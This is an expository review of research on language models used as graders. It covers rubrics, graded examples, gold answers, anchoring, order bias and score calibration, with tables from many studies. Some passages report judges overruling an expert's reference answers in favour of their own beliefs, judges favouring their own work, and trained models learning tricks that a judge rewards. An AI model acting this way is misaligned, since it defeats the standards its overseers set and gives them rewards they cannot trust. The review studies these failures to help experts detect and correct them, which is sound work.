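The ranking of these methods is unreliable, partly because Kubesch and colleagues had only one human grade for each exam and mostly ran each method once. The published percentages also fit different numbers of exams. The figure for the rubric alone is 21 out of 101, but 30.8 per cent fits 24 out of 78, and the 32.8 per cent for practice with reasoning fits 19 out of 58. If the judge failed to return a usable grade for some exams, or the team had set some aside as examples, the methods were not all tested on the same exams. Kubesch and colleagues acknowledge that none of the methods was good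 enough to grade real exams. Scanning errors, which the judge treated as the students' mistakes, may have made the task harder.

### Adding criteria to good examples

Zhao and colleagues ran the opposite test, giving GPT-4o five similar examples and then adding a rubric. The work was proofs by mathematical induction, which show that a statement holds for a first case and that each case implies the next. The rubric had seven items, such as proving the first case and stating the assumption that the next step relies on. The error on the four questions was:

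| Question | Examples only | Examples and rubric |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.4 | 16.7 |
| 2 | 16.7 | 15.9 |
| 3 | 16.3 | 14.9 |
| 4 | 17.6 | 13.7 |

Only the improvements on the third and fourth questions were statistically significant. So a rubric can help even when the examples are well matched, at least for work that divides into steps.

But the prompts differed in more than the rubric. Without the rubric, each example had a single grade, and the judge had to produce a number from 0 to 100. With it, each example listed the items it satisfied, and the judge made seven yes-or-no decisions, which were weighted equally to give the score. A judge can learn more from an example marked "emergency care: yes, driving warning: no" than from one marked "3". Some of the improvement attributed to the rubric may have come from these more detailed labels, or from the judge not having to calculate the overall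 score.

### Judges from 2026

The judges in these tests were mostly models from 2024, and better models might need less help or make better use of it. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested 19 models released between October 2025 and July 2026, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The models had to predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher had scored higher.

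Ten researchers scored 135 proposals, all written by Claude Opus 4.6, from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals that a researcher had scored at least two points apart and felt strongly confident about. Other researchers' scores agreed with that researcher's preference an estimated 77 per cent of the time.

The judges worked with no guidance, with the researchers' own rubric, with examples, or with both. The examples were far more extensive than in the classroom studies. Each prompt contained 90 proposals in full, together with researchers' scores, rankings and comments wherever their confidence was at least medium. These are the shares of pairs that the judges got right, with the average for all 19 models and the results for four of them:

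| Guidance | Average | Fable 5 | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 46% | 46% | 46% | 58% |
| Rubric | 52% | 60% | 51% | 48% | 59% |
| Examples | 54% | 54% | 35% | 53% | 65% |
| Both | 55% | 59% | 41% | 54% | 66% |

Random guessing would score 50 per cent. Fifteen of the 19 models did better with the rubric than with no guidance, and 12 did better with examples alone than with the rubric alone. The combination had the highest average score, but the uncertainty for a single model is about ten points either way. Averaging over 19 models doesn't remove much of it, because they all judged the same 92 pairs and four of the proposals appeared in ten pairs each. The eight-point difference between no guidance and the combination may be real, but the three-point difference between the rubric alone and the combination could easily be chance.

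"Rubric" is also a slightly misleading name for the second condition. The document gave one published research project as an example of a 5 and defined the levels by whose ideas a proposal resembled, from a typical language model's at 1 to a full-time researcher's at 5. As Sadler would have pointed out, those levels mean little to a judge who doesn't know how good ideas from these sources usually are.

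The judges often used the examples to infer an individual's tastes. One model inferred that a researcher tended to mark down ideas that relied heavily on synthetic data, and partly for that reason it slightly favoured the other proposal in the pair. Baig and colleagues regarded this as a flawed shortcut and possibly overfitting, and used the rubric alone for their main results.

The rubric told researchers to judge the idea, not how well it answered the question that had prompted it. The models received the same instruction, but when two proposals answered the same question, they based 42 per cent of their decisions on that question. Deleting the question from the prompt raised the accuracy of five leading models by an average of 17 points on these pairs. There were only 18 such pairs, but the gain suggests that experts who want a judge to ignore something should remove it from the prompt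 where possible, instead of adding a criterion against it.

Research proposals are an extreme test because the experts barely shared a standard. Before discussion, they agreed only 53 per cent of the time, and a single researcher supplied 38 of the 92 final preferences. Nearly a quarter of the disagreements raised in discussion came from different expectations about the world, such as whether a technique would work on other models. Neither a rubric nor a graded proposal can settle such questions. Where experts agree more, as they should about a sudden severe headache, current models may respond quite differently to the same two kinds of guidance. In Majumdar and colleagues' moderation tests, which are closer to that case and also used models from 2026, a detailed policy and the best set of examples performed almost equally well.

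## Gold-standard answers as a guide for graders

Wei et al. and Poličar et al. gave every judge a gold-standard answer, so their results show what rubrics and graded examples add to it, but not what the answer itself contributed.

A gold answer is a graded example that always has the maximum score, so graders can't learn from it where the lower grades begin. They also can't tell which of its features the physician requires, as the calculation about the 64 standards showed.

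How much this matters depends on the question. If a quiz asks for the capital of Australia, an answer either names Canberra or doesn't, so there are no grades in between. A reply to the headache patient can be good in several ways and fall short in many more.

### Questions with one right answer

In reference-guided grading, the judge receives a question, a gold answer and a new answer, and decides whether the new answer agrees with the gold one. Badshah and Sajjad (2024), in *Reference-Guided Verdict*, tested this on 100 questions from each of three sets. Three models that are now long out of date, including GPT-3.5, voted on whether each answer was correct, and so did three graduate students. On two sets whose answers are usually short, agreement between the models' vote and the students' vote, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.79 to 0.96. On TruthfulQA, which asks about popular misconceptions,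 it ranged from 0.72 to 0.79.

The models could often correctly grade answers to questions they had got wrong themselves, because comparing two answers is easier than finding the right one. This may also be why, in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, removing the criteria made no measurable difference once judges had the official answer.

Even a simple comparison with a gold answer needs some tolerance for differences in wording. When asked for Neil Armstrong's words on the moon, one model answered "one small step for man". The students accepted this, but the judges rejected it for leaving out the "a" in "a man". Badshah and Sajjad side with the judges. A historian might agree and a quizmaster probably wouldn't, but a gold answer can't show graders which standard to apply.

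In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) measured how much a gold answer helps judges on harder questions. Financial professionals spent about an hour per question writing 160 business and finance questions with worked answers. The team added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an older benchmark. Human experts then marked 1,200 answers from six models, five of which also served as judges.

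Each judge worked with no reference, with its own answer to the question, or with the human-written answer. This is how well GPT-4o agreed with the experts (kappa) when it had to pick the correct one of two answers:

| Questions | No reference | Its own answer | Human-written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o had answered correctly | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o had answered wrongly | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |

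GPT-4o judged fairly well without help on questions it could answer. On questions it couldn't answer, its own wrong answer misled it, and giving it a human-written answer restored most of the agreement. The other four judges showed the same pattern. With human-written answers, even the small Qwen 2.5-7B could judge better than GPT-4o did without them.

All of these judges date from 2024 or earlier. Current models would answer more of the questions correctly and so need the gold answers less often, but an expert who leaves out the gold answers still has to find out which questions the judge gets wrong.

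Having experts check a model's answers may work nearly as well as having them write the gold answers. Krumdick and colleagues also used GPT-4o's answers as references on questions where experts had confirmed that those answers were correct. Agreement across the five judges was 0.61 with these answers, 0.69 with the human-written ones and 0.46 with no reference, and the uncertainty ranges for the first two figures overlap. But a judge that uses its own answer as the reference tends to favour its own work more.

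### Answers that are right but incomplete

Many answers are correct but incomplete. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, tested whether judges detect what such answers leave out. The judges labelled answers as supported by a reference, partially supported or unsupported. For ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that need several facts to answer fully, Zhang used exact copies of the reference as complete answers and built partial answers from about half of the reference's facts.

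The judges worked in different ways, and these were their shares of correct labels:

| Method | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look for each of the answer's claims in the reference | 77.8% | 56.5% | 55.0% |
| Assess the whole answer with a short rubric | 85.0% | 72.0% | 69.8% |
| Look for each of the reference's claims in the answer | 97.5% | 93.3% | 86.8% |

A judge that starts from the answer can find all its claims in the reference and approve it without noticing what it leaves out. GPT-4.1 recognised only 16 per cent of the partial answers when it started from the answer, compared with 87 per cent when it started from the reference. In the headache case, "Go to A&E now" is consistent with the gold answer but omits the warning against driving.

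Starting from the reference works only if every omission from the answer counts as a fault. When Zhang labelled 60 answers by hand, using a less strict standard, checking the answer's claims did slightly better than assessing the answer as a whole. In another test, a language model wrote answers that were meant to be complete, in its own words, and judges that started from the reference called most of them incomplete. Some of those judgments may have been fair, because nobody had confirmed that the answers were complete. If some omissions are harmless, the expert has to say which parts of the reference are required.

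### Adding criteria to a standard answer

*Grade Like a Human* (Xie, Niu and colleagues, 2024) compared grading with only a standard answer to grading with more detailed guidance. An OpenAI model graded 40 student answers to each of six questions from an operating systems course in Hong Kong. One question was worth 15 marks, five for each of three parts, and a judge with only the standard answer would have to guess that split.

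Some prompts added the criteria that the teaching assistants had used to grade the same answers. Others used a rubric that a language model had refined after seeing a sample of graded answers. The table shows the average gap between the judge's score and the assistants' average score. The questions had different maximum marks, so the figures are comparable only within a row:

| Question | Standard answer | With assistants' criteria | With refined rubric |
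|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.97 | 4.51 | 4.05 |
| 2 | 5.90 | 5.90 | 5.70 |
| 3 | 2.85 | 2.40 | 2.35 |
| 4 | 5.45 | 4.78 | 3.38 |
| 5 | 10.90 | 9.62 | 6.03 |
| 6 | 9.22 | 10.55 | 8.72 |

The assistants' criteria reduced the error on four questions and increased it on one. The refined rubric had the smallest error on all six questions, but its sample came from the same 40 answers. If those answers stayed in the test, the rubric had an unfair advantage.

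The result was the opposite on six questions from Mohler, another computer science dataset, which has standard answers but no criteria. A language model wrote the finer rubric for these questions, and the error rose on five of the six. On two of them it roughly doubled, from 0.78 to 1.67 and from 0.90 to 1.83 on a scale of 0 to 5.

Xie and colleagues think the difficulty of the questions explains the difference. The operating systems questions involve several steps and often require running code, so the model needed detailed help. The Mohler questions are simpler (one asks what role a prototype program plays in problem solving), and a rubric may have stopped the model from using its existing knowledge.

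Another explanation is that the criteria came from different places. The teaching assistants had graded with their own criteria, which gave the judge the same advantage that Wei and colleagues' judge had on ISTUDIO. The Mohler graders had no such rubric, so the model had to generate one, which might not match how they graded. Both explanations fit the results. To tell them apart, someone would have to grade easy questions with written criteria and then give those criteria to the judge.

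### From a gold answer to a rubric

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models turn gold answers into rubrics. One gold answer explains how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man whose blood is dangerously acidic. It calculates a full dose of 780 milliequivalents but recommends about 150 over the first four hours, because rapid correction is risky. The rubric gives the highest weight, 5, to using the right formula and to recommending about 150. It gives a weight of 4 to explaining why the first dose is only partial, and 2 to commenting on how severe the acidity is.

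The gold answer alone does not show that the dose matters more than the comment. The weights do show this, but a language model assigned them, and the physician might have assigned different ones. The model may also add criteria that are not based on the gold answer. For one chemistry question, the whole gold answer is "Boric acid is more soluble in ethanol than in benzene." Only one of the rubric's seven criteria, the one about which solvent works better, could have come from that sentence. The model drew the other six from the question and its training.

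To see whether such rubrics help, the team trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on about 3,500 medical conversations from HealthBench. They tested it on another 1,000, using rubrics that physicians had written for each conversation. In one condition, the model learned to imitate expert answers directly. In the others, the team used reinforcement learning, with GPT-4o-mini rating the model's answers from 1 to 10. The conditions differed in what the judge had to go on:

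| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Plain rating | 23.9% |
| Rating against a gold answer | 31.7% |
| Rating with a generated rubric, written without a gold answer | 32.0% |
| Rating with a generated rubric, written from a gold answer | 35.9% |
| Rating with a human-written rubric | 34.8% |

Giving the judge a gold answer raised the trained model's score by almost eight points, and turning that answer into a rubric added another four. But a rubric written without a gold answer did just as well as the gold answer. Part of the gain could have come from the medical knowledge of OpenAI's o3-mini, which apparently wrote the generated rubrics and may have known more medicine than GPT-4o-mini.

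Gunjal and colleagues say that even their weakest rubric method significantly outperformed rating against a gold answer, but the difference is only 0.3 points. The run that scored 35.9 per cent appears to use the same recipe as one that scored 37.2 per cent elsewhere in the study, so differences of about a point mean little, including the apparent lead of generated rubrics over human ones.

These scores measure the trained model and only indirectly the judge. A judge can make many mistakes and still reward better answers on average, which may be enough for training. It can also agree with experts on ordinary answers but reward a trick that the model then learns to repeat. The test was also not neutral. It scored answers with rubrics, which probably favoured models trained on rubrics, and GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing.

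A separate test measured the judges directly. The team had o3 write a worse version of each of 3,027 clinician-approved answers, for example by removing a safety warning or replacing specific advice with generalities. People checked that each altered answer was worse. Judges of several sizes then rated both versions from 1 to 10, and a judge was counted as right if it gave the approved answer the higher score.

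Gunjal and colleagues show that every judge did better with a rubric than with a plain rating, and that the smallest judges gained most. Rubrics written from gold answers also worked better than rubrics written without them. These results appear in a chart without exact values.

No judge in this test had the gold answer as a reference, because the approved answer was one of the two being rated and the judge could have matched it. The rubrics written from gold answers probably gave judges a milder form of the same advantage. If they came from the approved answers, they listed the facts and warnings that o3 removed. The test therefore shows that such a rubric helps a judge notice damage to a gold answer. It provides much less evidence about whether the rubric helps with a good answer that takes a different approach.

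### Correct answers that differ from the gold one

A gold answer for an open-ended question is one of many good answers, so a judge that requires replies to match it will be too strict. A reply that tells the headache patient to call an ambulance and unlock the front door is sensible, but the physician's gold answer doesn't mention the door.

The same problem affects factual questions when the list of accepted answers is incomplete. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judges compared 624 answers with reference lists. They wrongly accepted five and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the lists had gaps.

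The study also looked at 26 answers that were counted as wrong under the reference lists but that human annotators considered correct. Judges given only the references scored these answers 0.29 to 0.34 on average, while judges given relevant retrieved facts scored them 0.65 to 0.78. So although a match with the gold answer is good evidence that an answer is right, a mismatch may only mean that the judge needs more information.

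### Errors in the gold answer

Gold answers are sometimes wrong, especially when a model has written them. Krumdick and colleagues checked the 40 reference answers GPT-4 had written for their MT-Bench questions and found that 15 were incorrect or reached the right result through invalid reasoning.

They then tested how such errors affect judges by editing good reference answers to reach the wrong conclusion in the same style. On the questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, agreement with the experts fell to 0.21, less than half the figure with no reference. A reference taken from a different question did not cause this drop, and agreement was 0.50. Judges can apparently ignore an irrelevant reference, but a plausible one with a mistake leads them to reject correct answers.

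Sometimes a judge noticed the mistake in the gold answer, overruled it and graded the response correctly. An expert would welcome this if a typo had changed "do not drive yourself" to "do drive yourself". But the same habit causes trouble when the judge overrules an expert's correct answer.

### When the judge disagrees with the gold answer

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, created such conflicts deliberately by replacing the gold answers to questions from four datasets with false ones. A random replacement was another answer of the same type from the dataset, so a question about a famous goalkeeper might get the name of someone who never played football. A plausible replacement might name a different goalkeeper. The judge then had to mark two answers, one that agreed with the new reference and one that agreed with the original. A judge that followed the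 reference would accept the first and reject the second.

With the original references, the judges below were right at least 91 per cent of the time on SciQ, a set of science questions. The table shows how far their accuracy fell, in percentage points, when the references changed:

| Judge | Random false reference | Plausible false reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | 59.8 | 13.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 49.3 | 19.1 |
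| GPT-4o | 48.7 | 22.0 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 13.8 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5 | 2.3 | 1.3 |

GPT-4o's accuracy with random replacements was 49.8 per cent, no better than guessing. The judges did worst when an answer matched the false reference, because they often marked it wrong anyway.

The drop seems to come from the judge's own knowledge, since it almost disappeared when Lee and colleagues replaced the reference with what the judge already believed. Judges also followed references more readily on facts that change quickly than on facts that never change, presumably because they held weaker beliefs about the changing ones. If the physician's local A&E department moves, a judge will probably accept the new address. It may resist her reference if she revises medical advice that had stayed the same for decades, which is when she most needs the judge to follow it.

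Prompting helped only partly. Stronger instructions to follow the reference reduced GPT-4o's drop on SciQ from 48.7 to 34.1 points with random replacements, but a few worked examples made no difference. Asking it to reason step by step increased that drop to 66.2 points but helped with plausible replacements.

Lee and colleagues conclude that larger models are no safer, and size alone did not help in their tests. But GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points on any dataset, and the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B did far better than the ordinary one. Training a model to reason may therefore have solved most of the problem on short factual questions. *Task Matters* (2025) is more pessimistic. It also found that GPT-4o tended to rely on its own knowledge when grading, and it warns that stronger models may do so even more. But its evidence about GPT-5.2 comes from other tests of conflicting information,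 not from that model's verdicts as a judge.

An expert can look for these conflicts before grading begins. Lee and colleagues found a judge's own answer by asking it the question without the reference, and an expert could do the same and compare the reply with the gold answer. If the two disagree, either the gold answer contains a mistake or the judge may not follow it when grading. The expert can then correct the gold answer or grade those questions personally.

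## How examples can bias or narrow a judge

Judges can follow an expert's examples too closely, even though they sometimes overrule an expert's gold answer. They may favour the verdict that appeared last or most often in the examples, or shift their scores towards those in the examples. They may also reward new work for resembling the good examples, or repeat the expert's grading mistakes. These problems need different fixes, since reordering the examples, for instance, doesn't correct a wrong grade.

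### The order and mix of verdicts

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) showed that the order of examples could greatly affect the accuracy of GPT-3, a model now many generations old. They gave a small version of it four film reviews labelled positive or negative, then asked it to label new ones. Changing only the order of the examples could move its accuracy from 54 per cent, close to chance, to 93 per cent.

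The model tended to repeat the most common label among the examples in its prompt and the most recent one. After three positive reviews followed by one negative, it called nearly 90 per cent of new reviews negative, although half of them were positive. The bias persisted with two examples of each kind if both negative ones came last. On factual questions, half of the model's answers repeated one of the four answers in the prompt, when only a quarter should have.

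A judge with these habits would block too many replies to the headache patient if the physician's examples ended with two drafts she had blocked. Models newer than GPT-3 are probably steadier, but in the Austrian exam study, Llama 3.3's grades still changed with the order of the sample exams.

People react to sequence too, but often in the opposite direction. Sadler observed that graders mark a middling essay down after a run of good ones, which psychologists call a contrast effect. GPT-3's tendency to repeat the last label would have pushed the mark up. The experiment with GCSE examiners fits the contrast pattern, since those who had studied scripts from the middle of each level marked more severely than those who had studied borderline ones. But this is only indirect evidence, because the experiment varied the samples examiners saw beforehand, not the essay they had just marked. An expert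 cannot safely assume that a strong example will shift every judge's marks in the same direction.

### Drift towards the scores on show

An irrelevant number can pull people's estimates towards it, an effect called anchoring. In an experiment by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25 per cent after the low number and 45 per cent after the high one.

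Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, looked for something similar in eight language models. The models scored 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the threshold for acceptance. In one condition, the prompt said that the text was a revision and gave an earlier score, which the researchers had picked at random from below the threshold. These are the changes for five of the models, compared with a prompt that had no such history:

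| Judge | Change in average score | Change in share accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 points |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 points |
| Llama 3.3-70B | −0.03 | +0.1 points |
| Llama 3.1-8B | −0.01 | +4.2 points |

For seven of the eight models, the average score fell by more than the choice of texts would explain, though for some the drop was tiny. With the history, Claude and GPT-4.1 would have rejected a good deal of work that they accepted without it.

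It is less clear that the number itself pulled the scores down. On one story, GPT-4.1's average fell from 5.00 to 4.36, with little difference between an earlier score of 1.0 and one of 3.9. Calling the story a revision was alone enough to lower the average to 4.80. But on a summary about relativity, GPT-4.1's score rose by about 0.27 for each extra point in the earlier score. The judge may have partly treated the low score as evidence that someone had already rejected the work, which would be reasonable if the score were genuine.

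A graded example gives the judge no such information, because its score belongs to a different piece of work. Drift from examples may therefore be weaker. But Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) report a case in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*. While testing a financial advice assistant, they added one example of a 4-point response to the judge's prompt, and the scores of unrelated responses shifted. This observation prompted their study.

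They then measured the effect of adding a reference answer marked 5 to a prompt that had only a rubric. Across five judges and two datasets, this changed between 35 and 49 per cent of the scores. GPT-4o changed 46 per cent of its scores on each dataset, usually by one or two points. But a reference answer also shows the judge what a correct response contains, so many of the new scores may have been better than the old ones. Although one answer can strongly affect a judge, we can't tell from these figures how much of the effect was bias.

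### Rewarding resemblance

Examples also suggest what good work looks like, and people copy more of their features than the expert intended. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied 14 datasets of questions for testing language models, written by paid workers who had read instructions with a few examples. On average, 73 per cent of the examples in a dataset's instructions shared one simple word pattern, and about 61 per cent of the workers' questions repeated it. In one of the datasets, Quoref, 36 per cent of the examples asked for the name of a person or thing in much the same words, and so did nearly 60 per cent of the workers' questions.

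Some of this might reflect the task, since "how long" is a natural way to ask about duration. Parmar and colleagues therefore had ten graduate students write questions with and without examples:

| Task | Pattern | Without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration of events | "How long" | 38% | 68% |
| Who or what a phrase refers to | "What is the name" | 8% | 32% |

Examples also reduced the number of different patterns from 10 to 4 on the first task and from 9 to 5 on the second. Ten people is a small sample, but the changes are large.

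These people were writing, not judging, and a writer has an obvious reason to imitate a model. The same study also tested what happens to a language model that learns from such narrow material. In DROP, a set of questions about numbers in a text, 62 per cent of the training questions asked how many points, yards, touchdowns or field goals there were. Parmar and colleagues trained one model on only those questions and another on the full set, then measured the overlap between their answers and the correct ones (F1, out of 100):

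| Training questions | Test questions with the pattern | Other test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Only those with the pattern | 75.7 | 31.8 |
| All | 76.0 | 78.9 |

The narrow training did almost no harm on familiar questions, so testing the model only on those would have missed the problem. The other questions were not harder, since the model trained on everything answered them slightly better than the familiar ones. The gap was largest on DROP and was usually smaller for larger models.

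A judge could fail in the same way if all of the physician's good examples began with "Call 999 now". It might agree with her on every draft that opened like that but mark down a safe reply that began by reassuring the patient. The moderation tests showed some sign of this. Judges given the most similar past posts as examples flagged too many harmless posts, though this may also be because most of those examples were violations. To test for this bias, the physician could write pairs of replies with the same medical content, one in the style of her examples and one in a different style, and check whether the judge consistently scores one style higher.

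### Mistakes that spread

Kapetanovic and colleagues at the messaging company Infobip also tested wrong labels on the company's data. People had classified 441 items from messaging campaigns as compliant, drifting from the rules or prohibited. An older model had labelled about half of them correctly, and GPT-4.1 then judged the items again.

The older model had got 222 items wrong. GPT-4.1 corrected 48 of them when it did not see the old label but only 25 when it did. The researchers deliberately attached a wrong label to each of the other 219 items, and GPT-4.1's accuracy on them fell from 76 to 68 per cent. Of the 167 items it had judged correctly without a label, it changed its answer on 17 to the wrong label it had seen.

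Like the earlier scores, each wrong label was attached to the item being judged. The closest evidence from reference material is that false gold answers led GPT-4o to reject correct responses. A single wrongly graded example should distort any one verdict less, but it can affect the verdict on every later answer that resembles it.

Disagreement among experts can spread to the judge in the same way. If two physicians graded the examples and only one required a driving warning, the judge would see similar drafts with different scores and no explanation for the difference. That may be why past cases seemed to hurt the data exploration judge in the Genie Code study.

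### One scored answer beside every candidate

*Xpertbench* exposes its judge to several of these risks at once, because ShotJudge marks every candidate's answer beside a single GPT-5 answer that experts have marked. If the experts marked GPT-5 too generously on some checkpoint, the judge may do the same for every candidate. A more distinctive risk comes from how closely an answer resembles GPT-5's. The judge can easily match passages and carry the experts' marks across when an answer is organised like GPT-5's, but it has less to match when an equally good answer takes a different approach.

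The choice of comparison model matters a great deal when a judge only has to pick the better of two answers. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, ranked 22 models by comparing each with one fixed model, and repeated this with every model in the fixed role. They compared each ranking with one based on votes by human users, using Kendall's tau:

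$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

With DeepSeek-V3 as judge, tau ranged from 0.32 to 0.58. If there were no ties, the judge agreed with the human ranking on the order of 66 per cent of pairs under the worst choice and 79 per cent under the best.

The worst choice was o3, the strongest model in the set. It beat every rival on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts gave little information about which rivals were better. Weak models had the opposite problem, and mid-range models usually worked best.

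By that reasoning, GPT-5 was a sensible choice for *Xpertbench*. A high-effort version came fifth of the 14 models and met about 59 per cent of the weighted checkpoints, so a typical example should contain both passes and failures. But ShotJudge marks checkpoints instead of picking a winner, so the choice of model may affect the two designs differently. Newer models have also overtaken GPT-5, and their answers will more often pass checkpoints for which the example shows only a failure.

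To find out whether the example biases ShotJudge, one could have experts mark a set of candidate answers without seeing the judge's marks, then run the judge on the same answers with different examples:

| Change to the example | Result that would reveal a bias |
|---|---|
| Replace GPT-5's answer with another model's, marked by the same experts | Candidates that resemble the new example gain marks and those that resemble GPT-5 lose them |
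| Use a stronger or weaker answer | Marks for all candidates rise or fall together |
| Keep GPT-5's answer but reverse a few of the experts' marks | Candidates' marks change on the same checkpoints |
| Remove the example | The judge agrees with the experts just as well, so the example was unnecessary |

Without the experts' marks on the candidates, the first test would show that the example matters but not which example leads to better judgements.

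### Correcting a scale and learning a standard

A judge can have the right idea of quality and use the scale badly, or use the scale perfectly with the wrong idea of quality. Suppose two judges score five headache drafts:

| Draft | Physician | Judge T | Judge U |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2.00 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 2.25 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 2.50 | 1 |
| D | 3 | 2.75 | 0 |
| E | 4 | 3.00 | 4 |

Judge T's scores are bunched together, but multiplying them by 4 and subtracting 8 reproduces the physician's scores exactly, so Judge T needs a new scale. Judge U's scores have the same average and spread as the physician's, but the correlation between the two sets is zero. Judge U needs a different standard, because stretching or shifting the scores can't make them match the physician's.

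GPT-3 was like Judge T on some prompts. In one case, it could distinguish good film reviews from bad ones but labelled too many as positive. Raising the probability required for a positive label from 50 to 68 per cent brought its accuracy to 94 per cent.

Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, found judges with the other problem. They treated each judge's scores as an arrow in a space with one dimension per item. Once the scores are centred on their average, the angle *θ* between a judge's arrow and the human one is given by

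$$\cos\theta = |r|$$

where *r* is the correlation between their scores. Stretching an arrow gives the judge's scores more spread but leaves the angle alone. To agree better with people about which work is good, the judge has to turn the arrow.

The researchers trained three open models to judge health advice in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness. In two further conditions, they used examples scored by people more heavily, but only with one model, Sarvam-M. A spread of 1 would match the human scores:

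| Condition | Models | Spread | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 3 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| A few examples in the prompt | 3 | 0.62 | 0.12 |
| Training on human scores | 3 | 1.07 | 0.13 |
| The same, plus training on human preferences | 3 | 1.08 | 0.13 |
| Training with examples in every prompt | 1 | 0.65 | 0.18 |
| Trained model, shown examples when it scores | 1 | 0.63 | 0.18 |

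Ordinary training brought the spread of scores almost exactly to the human level but barely changed their agreement with human scores, a result much like Judge U's. In the two conditions with more examples, the scores were about a third less spread out than people's but had the highest correlations with them. Even so, a correlation of 0.18 accounts for only about 3 per cent of the variation in human scores.

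Mukherjee and colleagues also measured how much of each model's change in scores pointed towards the human scores. As a share of the change's squared length, it was at most 3.5 per cent, and about 2 per cent in the two conditions with more examples. A random change across the 405 items would put only about 0.25 per cent of its squared length in any one direction, so the examples did move the judge towards the human scores, but not very far.

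The team also rescaled a trained model's scores to fit human ones, but this did not reproduce the gain from examples. That is largely to be expected, since rescaling can't reorder the answers on any one criterion. The comparison between conditions is weaker because the last two rows come from one model, while the others are averages over three models. The dataset had also merged the scores of its 15 human annotators into one set. If the annotators disagreed a great deal, no judge could have achieved a high correlation.

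An expert, such as a physician, should check the order of a judge's scores before correcting their level. If the judge's ranking is close to the expert's, 30 to 100 graded answers may be enough to correct the scale, as Sunkavalli found with essays. If the rankings differ, correcting the scale will make the judge look better calibrated, but it will still prefer the wrong answers.

### Criteria have similar faults

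Written criteria give judges no graded work to imitate, but irrelevant features of a rubric still affect their scores. When Li and colleagues listed the score levels from 5 to 1 instead of 1 to 5, their five judges changed 20 to 46 per cent of their scores, depending on the judge and dataset. Replacing the numbers with letters or Roman numerals changed 16 to 52 per cent. Some scores would probably have changed anyway, since language models can give different answers to the same prompt even on their most predictable setting.

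Position explains part of this. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) treats choosing a score level as a multiple-choice question and finds that six judges favoured options in particular places on the list. The order of the criteria also mattered. Wording can have similar effects. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* cites Weng and colleagues (2026), who found that safety judges changed their verdicts after minor rewording, even though the behaviour they were judging was the same.

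A criterion can also help one model judge better and make another judge worse. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, had judges score four answers to each question and counted a success when the best answer got the highest score. For maths questions, they added a sentence telling the judge to focus on valid reasoning, correct steps and an accurate final answer. With eight scores averaged for each answer, this raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 74.9 to 79.2 per cent but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 89.0 to 75.3. The test had only 183 maths questions, but the fall is too large to dismiss easily, and an expert reading the added sentence would have had no reason to expect it.

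Judges can read criteria too literally, as the pedantic graders in Ljubljana did. Experts can make this worse by rewording a rubric until it fits one batch of work. If the physician added "must mention A&E" because every good draft in her sample mentioned it, a judge might reject a draft that says "call an ambulance now". Lail and Markham avoided fitting their criteria to the results by settling the wording before they collected any scores.

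### What the remedies achieve

Balancing the labels removes one source of bias, but GPT-3 still favoured the last label it had seen. Zhao and colleagues therefore measured the bias directly. They kept the examples and replaced the new review with a meaningless input such as "N/A". A neutral model would call this positive half the time, but on one prompt GPT-3 gave "positive" a probability of 61.8 per cent. The correction divides each label's probability by its probability for the meaningless input:

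$$\hat{y} = \operatorname*{argmax}_{y} \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid \text{N/A})}$$

A review with a 58 per cent probability of being positive gets 0.58/0.618 = 0.94 for "positive" and 0.42/0.382 = 1.10 for "negative", so the verdict becomes negative. This correction raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. It does not transfer directly to grading, because a blank answer deserves a 0, not an equal chance of every score, so an expert would have to measure the bias on real answers with known grades.

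*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* arranges rubrics so that each score appears equally often in each position, which reveals a judge's preference for certain positions. Averaging verdicts across these arrangements should cancel much of that preference, but repeating the question in the same order would not.

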